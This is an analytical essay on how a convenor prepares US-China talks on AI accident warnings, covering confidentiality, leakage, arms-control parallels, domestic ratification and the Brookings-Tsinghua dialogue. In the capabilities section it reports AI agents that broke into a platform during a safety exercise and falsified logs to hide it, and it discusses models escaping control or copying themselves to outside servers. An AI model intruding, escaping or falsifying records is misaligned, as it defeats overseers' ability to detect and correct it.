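Suppose one of B's delegates mentions, late in a long meeting and through an interpreter, that the security service would prefer thirty days. If the convenor shares by default, she may repeat this to A unless he remembered to object. If she withholds by default, he is protected even if he forgets, but she has to ask him before she can use the remark. In a one-day mediation, that delay might prevent a settlement. She has a month, and B can't take back a disclosure about its security service, so withholding suits her better, and she already promised it in her one-page note to the delegations.

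Even a request for permission can reveal something. If the facilitator asks B's delegates whether she may tell A that they could name an official, they will suspect that A wants them to. She can make this less obvious by asking permission to share several points at once, including some that A has never raised.

She should also avoid promising more confidentiality than she can deliver. The Model Law stops parties from using statements made in a mediation as evidence in court, but it covers commercial disputes, and a discussion of AI accidents probably isn't one. A court or a parliamentary committee might therefore be able to demand her notes.

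### What a proposal gives away

Suppose B's delegates believe that the longest delay A would accept is one, three, five, seven or nine days, and think all five equally likely. On Monday the convenor meets A alone. On Tuesday she shows B a draft that sets the delay at five days. B's delegates assume that she wouldn't propose a delay A had just rejected, so they rule out one and three. Their estimate of the chance that A would accept seven days rises from two in five to two in three. B prefers a longer delay and now has a better reason to hold out for one, although the convenor has not repeated anything A said.

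It would be worse if she heard both sides and proposed the midpoint of their limits. B's delegates told her truthfully that their limit was three days. If they know that she always proposes the midpoint, and she proposes five days, they can work out that A's limit is seven. A's delegates can work out B's limit the same way.

She has several ways to give away less.

Waiting before making a proposal helps only if she does something in the meantime that could explain the number. A proposal made the day after a private meeting has an obvious source. If she first meets both delegations, talks to engineers and reads how other industries report accidents, the five days could have come from any of them. Suppose B's delegates then think she is equally likely to have taken the number from her talk with A or from a published rule that she would have used whatever A had said. They would then estimate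 the chance that A would accept seven days at about 53 percent instead of 67.

**Offering several options at once.** A list of deadlines, such as two, five and ten days, reveals nothing about what A told her if she would have offered the same list anyway. She can make sure of that by writing it before she meets anybody. If she deletes the ten-day option after meeting A, B's delegates will guess why. But a list written in advance makes no use of what she learns in the meetings.

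She can report only that some delay would suit both sides, without saying how long. B's delegates, whose own limit is three days, then learn only that A would accept at least three.

| What the convenor does | What B can still believe A's limit to be | B's estimate of the chance that A would accept seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a list she wrote before meeting anyone | 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 days | 40% |
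| Reports only that an overlap exists | 3, 5, 7 or 9 days | 50% |
| Proposes five days after meeting A alone | 5, 7 or 9 days | 67% |
| Proposes the midpoint of the two limits | 7 days | 100% |

Reporting an overlap has two weaknesses. If there is none and she says so, B's delegates know that A's limit must be one day, the only possibility below three. If she has promised to report overlaps, they can infer the same from her silence. B's delegates can also use the report to probe A's limit. They could tell her that their minimum is seven days, and if she still reported an overlap, they would know that A could accept seven. She can limit the probing by reporting only once on each subject, so that they can't try one number after another, but she can't stop them from exaggerating the first time.

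Questions leak information in the same way as proposals. If the convener meets delegation A and then asks delegation B, for the first time, whether it would mind naming the company involved in an accident, B's delegates will conclude that A brought it up. Taking the same written list of questions to both delegations avoids this.

None of these methods is perfect, because B can learn something about A whenever the convenor acts on what A told her. She has to judge whether using an answer is worth what it reveals. It may well be worth it to rescue a subject that both delegations were about to abandon, but probably not to save an hour's discussion of a deadline.

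### Know-how and hidden capabilities

A party loses some bargaining power if its acceptance limit leaks. In talks on advanced AI, a delegate can also leak information that changes what the other country can build or attack. Guest and Williams distinguish two dangers. Proliferation is the spread of knowledge about how to build systems that a rival could use as weapons. Unintended capabilities disclosure occurs when a rival learns how advanced a country's systems are, against its government's wishes.

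Proliferation is a danger even when talks cover only safety, because some safety methods also make a model more useful. Guest and Williams give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This training makes a model less likely to do harm, but also better at following instructions, including those from a military.

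A participant may reveal a capability on purpose, hoping to build trust, or the others may infer it from a remark that sounded harmless. If a delegate mentions that a lab has begun testing whether its models can help with a certain kind of weapon, listeners may conclude that the models are close to being able to do so. If one delegation keeps returning to AI-designed bioweapons or cyberattacks, the other may suspect that the first has seen something alarming at home. Even if the suspicion is wrong, it may affect what the other country does.

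Guest and Williams describe several ways a rival could exploit such knowledge. It could attack a weakness it had heard about, or avoid a field in which the other country was strong. If it had held back because it didn't know what the other country could do, it might now act more boldly. They are less sure that disclosure makes countries race harder to build AI. They cite two formal models. More disclosure makes a race more dangerous in one, but in the other it does so only when a small lead makes a developer much more likely to win.

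They still find plenty to talk about. In general, a subject is safer if people can discuss it using only public information.

| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Labs' safety practices | Lessons from carrying out risk assessments and outside audits | Details of how a lab audits a particular model |
| Regulation | Whether a country needs one AI regulator or several | Dangers that officials have seen in unreleased models |
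| Routes to catastrophe | Published research | Problems that a lab has found but not published |
| Stopping the spread of dangerous AI | When researchers should publish their work | How labs protect their models from theft |
| Technical safety | Detecting abnormal behaviour, or making systems safe when they interact | Better ways of training models with human feedback |
| Testing models | Tests of whether a model can escape human control | Tests of whether it can help with an attack |

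The last row is out of date. Guest and Williams argued in 2024 that a rival would struggle to turn a model's ability to escape control into a weapon against another country. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models have since broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. An agent that can do that has most of the skills of a good hacker. Guest and Williams also warned that tests for escape could help people build more capable agents, and a convenor should now treat that warning as their main point.

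Private consultation can reduce these risks. If a delegate says too much, the rival delegation isn't there to hear it, and the convenor can suggest that he not repeat it. Each side can also tell her which subjects to keep off the agenda without explaining why in front of the other side.

Private consultations can also make leaks more likely. People are less careful in a friendly private conversation. The convenor may not recognise a sensitive technical detail, and she learns both sides' secrets, while each delegation knows only its own. The risk is greater with paired hosts if one person from each host attends both private meetings to guard against bias. An American engineer who describes an unreleased model is then describing it to someone from a Chinese institution.

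Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on what she asks. It is fairly safe to say in a private meeting that a minister would find a deadline embarrassing, but unwise to explain how a lab traces an escaped model.

She planned to ask each delegation how it would hear about an accident in the other country if there were no arrangement. A truthful answer might reveal an intelligence source. It would be better to ask how soon the delegates think their country would know, and to tell them she doesn't want to hear how.

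### Transparency and security in arms control

Arms negotiators have long faced a related problem. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that an agreement to limit weapons must let each side see enough to know that the other is complying, but not so much that it gains a military advantage. Often no level of inspection meets both conditions.

An example with invented numbers illustrates their model. Suppose a secret attempt to build a banned weapon costs a country 1, succeeds one time in ten, and is worth 60 if it succeeds, so the country gains 5 on average by cheating. In return for complying, it receives concessions worth 10, which it loses if the weapon appears or if the other side catches it trying. If foreign spies detect 20 percent of failed attempts, it loses the concessions 28 percent of the time. Its average loss is then 2.8, less than the 5 it gains by cheating,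 so it cheats. To deter it, the other side would have to detect about 45 percent of failed attempts, and might need on-site inspectors to do so. But inspectors who search a base for a banned weapon also learn how to attack the base. If they would learn too much, the country will refuse to let them in, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War. In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was still hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not trust German promises without inspections. In the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the three arms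 races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

A private conversation is much less intrusive than an inspection, but Coe and Vaynman point out that even a voluntary report can let a rival infer things its author left out. A warning about an AI accident is one such report. A country that warns within a day that a model has copied itself to outside servers also reveals that it has a model capable of this and can detect the escape within a day. A country may therefore ask for more time before it has to give a warning, to hide how good or bad its monitoring is. A convenor who assumed that the country only wanted to avoid embarrassment would look for the wrong compromise.

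AI makes the trade-off harder because the same systems have civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that states may want to limit competition over a military technology without giving up its civilian uses. An inspector in a data centre that serves both hospitals and an army could hardly look at one without seeing the other. The same problem may affect the incident channel that the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

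### Who else is listening

Delegates talk to their governments, and some are required to. Delegation A does little harm by telling its own ministry what it told the convenor, but it will also report what the convenor said, including any hint about delegation B. She should speak to each delegation as if an official of its government were in the room. At the start, she can also ask whom the delegates will report to and whether they will do so in writing.

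Interpreters and assistants also hear everything, and UNCITRAL recommends a confidentiality agreement that covers them. Such an agreement would not protect the convenor against an intelligence service.

Interception can expose an acceptance limit directly. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, which limited the number of battleships, Japan asked for a fleet 70 percent as large as the American one. American codebreakers read telegrams in which Tokyo told its delegates that they could go down to 60 percent if they had to. The United States held out for 60, and Japan accepted it along with a freeze on new fortifications in parts of the Pacific. Herbert Yardley, who ran the codebreaking office, told the story in *The American Black Chamber* (1931). The Americans had proposed 60 percent from the start and might have insisted on it anyway, but the telegrams showed them that they could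 do so without losing the treaty.

Guest and Williams leave espionage out of their analysis, so convenors have little written advice on it. Some precautions are easy: the convenor can meet delegations in person, leave phones outside, and use the telephone only to check sentences she is about to say openly. She should never write both sides' limits on one page. A determined government could probably defeat all of these precautions, and the only sure way to protect a secret is not to ask for it. One advantage of getting only estimates from retired officials is that estimates are less useful to a spy than a ministry's written instructions.

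### The case against secrecy

When a convenor keeps talks secret, people who had no part in them often distrust the result, as developing countries did when the Danish draft leaked at Copenhagen. Guest and colleagues recommend confidentiality for the kind of dialogue they have in mind, but accept that it can seriously reduce accountability. They cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the risks of genetic engineering. Its main organiser, Paul Berg, believed that inviting journalists made the scientists' recommendations more legitimate.

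The delegations also have reason for concern, because neither can check what the convenor says about the other. Jerome lists critics' objections to private meetings in mediation: the mediator controls what each side knows, she may misreport a remark or repeat it out of context, and one side may suspect that the other has won her over. A convenor who cared only about avoiding a breakdown, like the mediator in Kydd's model, might overstate A's firmness to B, and B could find out only by asking A.

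Commercial mediation gives some protection to a party misled by a mediator. Under the UNCITRAL Model Law, a court may refuse to enforce a settlement if the mediator seriously breached professional standards and the party would not have signed otherwise. If a delegation to an unofficial dialogue is misled, it can only stop attending.

The convenor can make her account easier to check by having each delegation approve in writing the sentences she will use to report its views. She can then read them aloud at the start of the joint session and invite corrections. If she has slanted one of them, the delegation she is quoting will notice.

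She can also publish her procedure while keeping the answers secret. Outsiders could then know that she met both sides, how long the meetings lasted, which questions she asked and what rule she followed for passing on what she was told. This would not satisfy people who wanted to take part, but it would let them object to the process before the delegations produced a result.

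## Domestic audiences and why private acceptance may not hold at home

Even if both delegations at the accident-warning talks answer the convenor honestly and nothing leaks, they may settle on a deadline that one of their countries never adopts, because a legislature, ministry or security service rejects it. Confidential talks can make rejection more likely, since the people deciding may be hearing about the deadline for the first time.

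### Agreement at two levels

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international bargaining as a two-level game. Negotiators from each country work out a tentative agreement at one level, and each needs the approval of people at home at the other. Robert Strauss, who led the American side in the trade talks of the late 1970s, said he spent as much time negotiating with industry, unions and Congress as with foreign governments.

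Putnam calls this approval ratification, but he means more than a vote in parliament. An agency, an army or a trade union can block an agreement that depends on its cooperation. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special say in whether Japan ratified the London Naval Treaty. The theory therefore applies to China as well as the United States, although outsiders will find it harder to tell who in Beijing has to agree.

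A country's win-set is the set of agreements that people at home would approve. A deal can last only if it lies in both countries' win-sets. People at home can accept or reject the text, but if they change it, the negotiators have to negotiate again with the other side.

Suppose that in the accident-warning talks, A's legislature, which has to pay for the scheme, would vote for five days at most, and B's security service refuses to clear any message to a foreign government in less than ten days.

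| Who has to agree | Delays they would accept | Delays that suit everyone so far |
|---|---|---|
| Both delegations | A's: up to seven days; B's: three or more | Three to seven days |
| A's legislature | Up to five days | Three to five days |
| B's security service | Ten days or more | None |

Country A's real limit is the lowest limit held by anyone in A who can block the agreement, and Country B's is the highest held by anyone in B who can block it. Here the limits are five and ten days, so there is no zone of agreement. A convenor who had consulted only the delegates would have concluded that there was a zone of four days.

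Putnam distinguishes two ways of failing to keep a promise. In voluntary defection, a government could keep its word but prefers to cheat. In involuntary defection, the negotiator is sincere but cannot get the agreement approved at home. A convenor can't detect involuntary defection by judging whether the delegates are sincere.

Divisions at home can also make an agreement possible. At the Bonn summit in 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus, Japan promised faster growth and the United States promised to lift its controls on oil prices. Each promise had supporters inside the government that made it, but too few to win without foreign pressure. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus but acted reluctant in public, and American negotiators occasionally invited foreign governments to press them harder on oil imports. A convenor should therefore ask who at home would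 welcome a proposal, as well as who would block it.

Negotiators also use their opponents at home as a bargaining tool. During the Panama Canal talks, the American Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that sixty-seven senators would have to accept the treaty. This was true, but it also gave the Americans a reason to refuse concessions. Delegates may exaggerate their legislature's limits as well as their own. The convenor can check claims about a legislature against its past votes, but security services rarely leave a comparable record.

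### What privacy makes possible

David Stasavage, in *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004), used a game-theoretic model to compare bargaining in public with bargaining behind closed doors. People at home can't tell whether a negotiator who compromises had good reasons or was too soft, so negotiators who bargain in public may take a hard line to prove their loyalty.

Suppose the public believes that 70 percent of negotiators are loyal and the rest are too friendly to the other side. Friendly negotiators always compromise. Loyal ones compromise only when their technical briefing supports it, which happens half the time. Of every 100 negotiators, 30 friendly and 35 loyal ones compromise, so the public should give a negotiator who compromises only a 54 percent chance of being loyal. Only loyal negotiators hold out, so one who worries about her reputation may do so even when her briefing indicates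 that a compromise would be better for her country.

John Fingleton and Michael Raith's *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* found a similar problem when negotiators want to look skilled. If the people they represent can watch the whole negotiation, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to hide their weakness, which makes delay and breakdown more likely.

European ministers seem to avoid bargaining in public when they can. *Negotiating with your mouth full* (Kleine and Huntington, 2024) studied meetings from 1990 to 2019 of the Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate laws. Ministers increasingly used informal breaks, especially lunch, when nobody takes minutes, and often discussed controversial subjects then. The use of breaks was linked to reforms that opened the Council to the public and to ministers' worries about Eurosceptic opponents at home.

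Privacy also makes it easier to give way. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) models a crisis in which the leader making a threat and the leader receiving it both have an audience at home. A private threat is less credible than a public one, but it can be just as effective, because the leader who receives it can give in without looking weak. Kurizaki's example is the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt let British ministers know privately that the United States would mark the border where it wanted if the tribunal hearing the dispute deadlocked. The British judge on the tribunal then sided with the Americans on the main points.

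A convenor makes no threats, but she can likewise let a side back down in private. If B has publicly asked for thirty days, its delegates can tell her that it would accept three and put off explaining the change at home. They will have to explain it eventually, because the final agreement will state the number of days.

Private talks can also stop leaders from competing to make public promises. Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar's *Pre-negotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005) explains why leaders make such promises before talks even when everyone would be better off if nobody did. A leader who has promised voters a certain result would suffer politically for accepting less, and the other side, knowing this, concedes more.

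A simplified example shows the problem. Suppose country A will accept a delay of at most seven days, and country B will accept no less than three. Each country's gain is the number of days between the agreed delay and its limit. A can publicly promise a delay of at most four days, and B can promise at least six. Breaking a promise hurts a government as much as losing three quarters of a day. Suppose also that the two countries settle on the delay that makes the product of their gains largest, a standard assumption in bargaining theory.

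| Who makes a public promise | Agreed delay | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 days | 2 | 2 |
| Only A | 4 days | 3 | 1 |
| Only B | 6 days | 1 | 3 |
| Both | 5 days | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A and B each gain more by making a promise, whatever the other does. So both make promises, break them, and end up worse off than if neither had made one. If each side lost more than two days by breaking a promise, they would reach no agreement. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2009) shows that such promises can even lead to war when neither side has private information.

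A convenor can try to prevent this by consulting early and asking both sides not to name a number in public before the joint session. Each side still has a reason to break that understanding, but everyone would notice if it did, so the understanding is easier to enforce than honesty about limits. However, retired officials may not be able to stop a minister from giving an interview.

### Why private assurances may be worth less

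Leaders can be punished at home for breaking a public promise, which is also the main argument against relying on private ones. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a public confrontation in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down is punished at home, and this "audience cost" rises as the confrontation continues. Leaders who are bluffing therefore want to back down early, so those who stay in show that they are serious. But nobody at home will punish a delegate for privately telling the convenor "we could live with five days" if that turns out to be false.

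Surveys give this theory only partial support. Michael Tomz found that audience costs were higher when a country backed down after fighting had begun, but found no evidence that presidents could control the size of these costs before then. Trager points out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that this fits badly with Fearon's model, in which leaders choose how much to stake. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports an experiment in which 1,203 Americans judged how likely a country was to stand firm in an imagined crisis. Public and private threats both raised their estimates, but public threats raised them slightly more.

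Officials have to weigh thousands of messages, far more than people see in a survey. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) analysed over 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63. For each week, it measured what the Soviet Union and East Germany said publicly, what they told American officials in private, and how determined the White House thought the Soviets were. Private statements affected the White House's judgement more than public ones, but material actions mattered more than either. Neither kind of statement had much effect once actions were taken into account.

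Katagiri and Min think private messages did better than public ones because they were more focused. American monitors recorded more than 10,700 Soviet public items on Berlin in those years, and many of them were meant for other audiences. Even a dramatic public signal can be hard to interpret. In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the United States put its forces on high alert to show the Soviet Union that it was serious, but many Soviet leaders concluded that President Nixon wanted to distract Americans from Watergate.

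The Berlin study covers one crisis, and its private messages came from governments that could carry out their threats. A retired official who says her government could accept five days has no such authority. The study suggests that officials may pay attention to a private message, but not that they should believe an outsider's estimate.

Anthony Wanis-St. John, in *Back Channel Negotiation* (2011), raises a different objection to secrecy. Back channels help leaders reach a first agreement because opponents don't know there is anything to oppose. But when the agreement becomes public, the opponents are still there and nobody has tried to persuade them. The secret Oslo talks bypassed the official Israeli and Palestinian delegations, which were still negotiating in Washington. In 1995 Israel's parliament approved the second Oslo agreement by only 61 votes to 59. Suicide bombings had also turned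 many Israelis against the process, so secrecy explains at most part of the opposition.

Half-secret talks also create a problem for mediators. According to Tufts University's published summary of a talk on negotiation, when people know about a process but not its details, mediators can't say publicly who is obstructing it, and they get blamed when it stalls.

These arguments mostly apply to different stages. Delegates need privacy while they work out what might be possible, but they should tell the people who can block a proposal about it before the text is finished. Otherwise those people may react as the excluded governments did at Copenhagen. At the start, the convenor and both delegations can agree on a date when each delegation will begin to consult more widely at home.

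### Bringing results home

Unofficial participants cannot commit their governments, so even if everyone in the room supports a proposal, officials who were not there still have to accept it.

A workshop may change how a participant sees the other side, but his colleagues at home have not had the same experience. If it changes him so much that he comes back sounding like the other side, they may stop listening to him. Kelman called this the re-entry problem. He described participants from the two sides as an "uneasy coalition", and thought that it should remain uneasy so that the participants kept their credibility at home.

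Participants in AI dialogues may also risk their careers. Guest and colleagues warn that some outsiders could see meetings between Americans and Chinese as improper dealings with an adversary, and that officials could take them for unauthorised attempts to influence foreign policy. They recommend making sure that participants understand the limits of each other's influence. Otherwise, if a delegate supports early warnings and his employer then opposes such warnings, the other participants may think he deceived them.

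An idea must pass through several steps before a government adopts it, and it can fail at any of them. Suppose a delegate has an 80 percent chance of getting a hearing from the right official, the official has a 50 percent chance of supporting the idea, and the ministry then has a 50 percent chance of adopting it. The chance that the country adopts the idea is then 20 percent. If the odds are the same in the other country and the two decisions are independent, the chance that both adopt it is 4 percent. It could be higher in practice, because one government's interest may encourage the other's.

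Ideas are more easily accepted at home when they come from officials. When the Biden administration used Track II to float proposals for military talks, as Beran described, the officials who had suggested them were waiting for the response. A convenor can look for similar opportunities by asking each delegation which questions its government would like answered.

After the joint session, she can also prepare each delegation for re-entry by calling it separately and helping it write an account for its government. The two accounts must describe the same terms but can give different reasons for them. A might explain that five days is early enough to protect its networks, and B that five days is long enough to avoid sending false alarms.

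### Pressures in Washington and Beijing

Both governments have presented AI to their own people as a contest. The White House called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. According to KPBS, in the weeks before the September 2026 summit the Trump administration threatened sanctions and accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property by "distilling" American models, or training a model on the answers of a better one. Beijing accused Washington of using a "Cold War playbook" to hold back Chinese AI. After such statements, officials in either country would have to explain why they were sharing accident reports with the other.

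American supporters of dialogue sometimes justify it as a way to compete with China. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports a speech by Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing. Chu argued that talks let the United States see China's successes and failures in AI, and that without talks it could not understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. This argument might persuade a sceptical senator, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them reason to suspect that an accident-warning system is a way of gathering intelligence.

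In the United States, several institutions could obstruct an agreement. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* (2024) argued that the Biden administration probably lacked the authority to regulate private uses of AI, and that a general AI law would struggle to pass Congress and would face challenges in court. So an American delegate who says his government could report a lab's accident within five days is guessing what the lab would disclose and what the law would require. Unless a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California's frontier AI law of September 2025 gives developers fifteen days to report it to the state, so a lab could obey the law and still report too late for the government to give a five-day warning.

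The Chinese foreign ministry, rather than a technology regulator, led China's side of the official talks in May 2024. According to Project Syndicate, China's leaders treated AI talks primarily as a matter of relations with the United States and resisted American efforts to separate AI risks from export controls. It added that few Chinese experts or company heads dared to contradict national policy. A Chinese engineer may know that a lab could confirm an accident in three days, but not whether the foreign ministry would refuse to send warnings until the United States relaxed its controls on chips.

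Attitudes may have changed since then. Shanahan told KPBS that his Chinese counterparts had begun to admit that China was behind in some areas and to argue that AI was too important not to discuss. Some participants said that the Trump administration was less engaged with Track II than earlier administrations, so American delegates may find it harder to get officials at home to listen. Both accounts come from people in the dialogues, so they are limited evidence of what either country's leadership would approve.

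A delegate's answer can also go out of date. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) presents a model in which hawkish leaders facing voters may reject deals that would benefit both countries. One plausible reason is that voters have less need for a tough negotiator once a dispute is settled. The United States will hold congressional elections in November 2026, so an American delegate's answer from the summer may no longer be accurate by autumn.

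### How to test a private yes

When B's delegates say "we could accept five days", they are forecasting what several people at home will do. The convenor can ask them to list those people and estimate how likely each is to agree. Suppose they say 90 percent for the foreign ministry, 60 percent for the security service and 80 percent for the leadership. If the three decisions are independent, the chance that all three agree is about 43 percent. But ministries often follow the leadership, so the decisions may not be independent, and she should also ask who decides first.

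She can then ask the delegates to write two sentences that a minister could use to defend the agreement in public, and two that an opponent would use to attack it. If they can't write a convincing defence, their minister may struggle too. She also learns which words to avoid in the draft.

Past decisions and published rules provide another check. B's delegates could describe the last time their security service cleared an urgent message to a foreign government, and how long it took. If the delegates are Chinese, she can ask about China's cybersecurity rules, which since November 2025 have required network operators to report serious incidents to the authorities within four hours. The rules may not cover an escaped AI model, and telling a Chinese regulator is much easier than telling Washington. But if a delegate says his government would not hear of an accident for ten days, she has good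 reason to ask why.

Between the first and second private meetings, the delegates can show officials at home the list of deadlines that the organizer wrote before meeting anyone, and ask which ones those officials could defend. The organizer should then ask the delegates which offices responded and what they said. If nobody objected, it may be because nobody read the list. A request to change a particular word is better evidence than a lack of objections, because it shows that somebody has thought about the text. Consulting more people makes a leak more likely, so she should agree with the delegates beforehand on whom they will ask.

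The Berlin documents suggest that actions are more informative than words, so she can also propose a small action. The governments could each name a contact person and exchange practice warnings about an accident that is already public. This would take almost no money or effort and reveal no secrets, but somebody in each capital would have to authorise it. If B's delegates can't get permission for a practice warning, she should doubt their forecast that B would send a real warning within five days.

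Finally, if the dialogue meets every year, she can record the forecasts and compare them with what the governments did. If a delegation gives ten proposals an 80 percent chance of approval each and its government approves only three, she should put less weight on what that delegation next says it could accept.

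## How AI talks between states have been prepared

Before 2026, the American and Chinese governments had held only one official dialogue on AI. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, called it "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" on a Brookings podcast in July 2026. He said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome. He did not name the meeting, but he said the Biden administration had tried only once, so he must have meant the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

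Brookings and a Chinese university have run an unofficial dialogue on AI for much longer, and they prepared it far more thoroughly. But nothing they have said publicly suggests that they consulted each side separately to prepare it.

### Two agendas in Geneva

Geneva was a Track I meeting, so the participants spoke for their governments, but they came to talk about different things.

| | United States | China |
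|---|---|---|
| Who led | Tarun Chhabra, a White House official for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's envoy for emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Subjects it stressed | The safety of advanced AI, and misuse of AI, including by China | AI risks, but also economic development, the role of the United Nations and American restrictions on Chinese AI |
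| Technology controls | Not open to negotiation, as officials told reporters beforehand | A grievance that the delegation raised in the meeting |

The two governments published separate accounts afterwards and no joint statement.

The American and Chinese delegations had plenty of time to prepare for their talks on AI. Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks six months earlier, and in January 2024 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed to hold them that spring. The Chinese delegation also knew from the press that the Americans would not negotiate over technology controls. So the two sides may have understood each other's agendas well and simply disagreed about them.

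A private consultation could not have removed that disagreement, but it might have helped the delegations work around it. A go-between might have learned, for example, that Yang's delegation would spend most of the day on accidents if it could first state its objection to the controls. Nobody has said publicly whether China would have accepted such an arrangement.

Hass did not serve in the Biden administration, so his account is second-hand. He also said that in seven years of unofficial talks he had seen some meetings produce no apparent progress and others produce a lot. One bad meeting in Geneva is therefore weak evidence about how well the officials prepared. The governments never held a second round under Biden, so we don't know whether another meeting would have gone better.

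### What Brookings and Tsinghua did beforehand

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. They had completed 11 rounds by January 2025. Members of both teams described their methods in a public Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

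Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said the organisers published nothing about it for the first few years, which took pressure off the conversations. They also left time for dinners and private chats. When the pandemic forced the meetings online, the participants already knew each other.

Before the early rounds, the two teams exchanged memos on how each understood particular topics. Meserole thought the most useful ones dealt with how AI systems fail. If American officials believe Chinese engineers don't know that a targeting system can misread unfamiliar images, they may expect China to deploy such a system without proper testing and feel that they have to hurry too. A memo showing that the Chinese team understands the problem weakens that reason to hurry.

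These memos differ from a private consultation because the other team reads them, so each team includes only what it is willing to show. That makes them good for definitions and technical understanding but nearly useless for finding the limits of what a team would accept. But a convenor can't misreport them, because both sides have read them.

The teams also wrote scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, said the teams began with simple hypotheticals and later played games in which Americans and Chinese were on the same side. She wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Even the first attempt included AI and nuclear weapons, and the participants were able to discuss them.

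Sometimes the American team chose the scenario and sometimes the Chinese team did. Schneider said the choices showed what each side feared most, and that writing a scenario also helped a team work out its own concerns. The convenor of the accident-warning talks could copy this by asking each delegation to invent an accident before it arrives. If A's delegates describe a model that escapes by itself and B's describe a foreign hacker stealing one, she learns, without asking either for a limit, that they mean different things by "accident".

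The third method was a glossary. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, said the participants noticed early that they lacked shared definitions. They published a joint list of terms in August 2024. Dong Ting, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre who joined the working group in 2023, said its members discussed "meaningful human control" partly to find out why the two countries understood the phrase differently. The five recognised nuclear powers had set a precedent with a glossary of nuclear terms, which they published in 2022 after ten years of work, according to Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director.

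Xiao also described preparation within China, where the centre drew on more than 20 experts. Many of them did not attend every round, and they held their own meetings between rounds. If the centre asked these experts in confidence about their hopes and fears, the meetings were close to private consultations, because the centre was a host of the talks as well as the base for the Chinese team. But Xiao presented the meetings as a way to follow new technology, and she did not mention passing anything from them to Brookings.

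Consulting several experts also keeps a convenor from mistaking one person's opinion for "the Chinese view". Hass had the impression that the Chinese participants doubted that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human thinking, would come soon. Xiao replied that Chinese scientists fiercely disagree about this among themselves.

None of the speakers described the organisers meeting each team alone to learn what it could accept. The speakers were explaining to the public what had made the dialogue work, so they might have mentioned such meetings if they thought them important. They might also have considered such meetings confidential.

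The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had eleven rounds to get to know each other, and nothing they said committed a government, so preparation may not explain why their dialogue went differently from the talks in Geneva. Politics also hindered the dialogue despite its preparation. Xiao said that new sanctions made the talks harder and that tension between the two countries had limited their progress.

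### The claim about nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. People connected with Track II talks give those talks different amounts of credit for this. Kahl said only that the dialogue had revealed agreement on the principle and that the presidents later endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, traced the leaders' agreement to the glossary. Shanahan, the retired general, made the strongest claim, telling KPBS that years of Track II work had made the agreement possible.

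The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kahl was then the Pentagon's head of policy, and he took over the American delegation to the dialogue only after leaving government. On the American side, the principle seems to have passed from the government to the dialogue at least as much as the other way.

The harder question is why China agreed. There are several explanations that don't involve Track II:

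- American officials had asked openly. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said that the United States, Britain and France had all made this commitment and invited China and Russia to do the same.
- The promise cost China little. It had announced no plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and the statement included no inspections.
- Lima was Biden's last meeting with Xi as president, and both governments probably wanted something to announce.

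If the principle was easy to accept, experts in an unofficial dialogue and leaders at a summit would have agreed on it independently, so the order of events proves little. Counting only the idea that succeeded would also overestimate the dialogue's influence. Xiao said that the experts had discussed target identification, compliance with international law, training data and system safety, but the presidents announced no specific measures on any of these.

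It is still plausible that the dialogue helped. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that almost everyone in the war games stressed keeping humans in the loop. If Chinese participants reported this in Beijing, officials there would have known that American experts accepted the principle and that their own experts saw no harm in it. That could have made agreement quicker or the wording easier to settle. Showing that it did would require tracing the agreed sentence back through a memo or a meeting, ideally with a Chinese official's help. No such account is public, and without one there is no good reason to accept Shanahan's stronger claim that the agreement depended on Track II.

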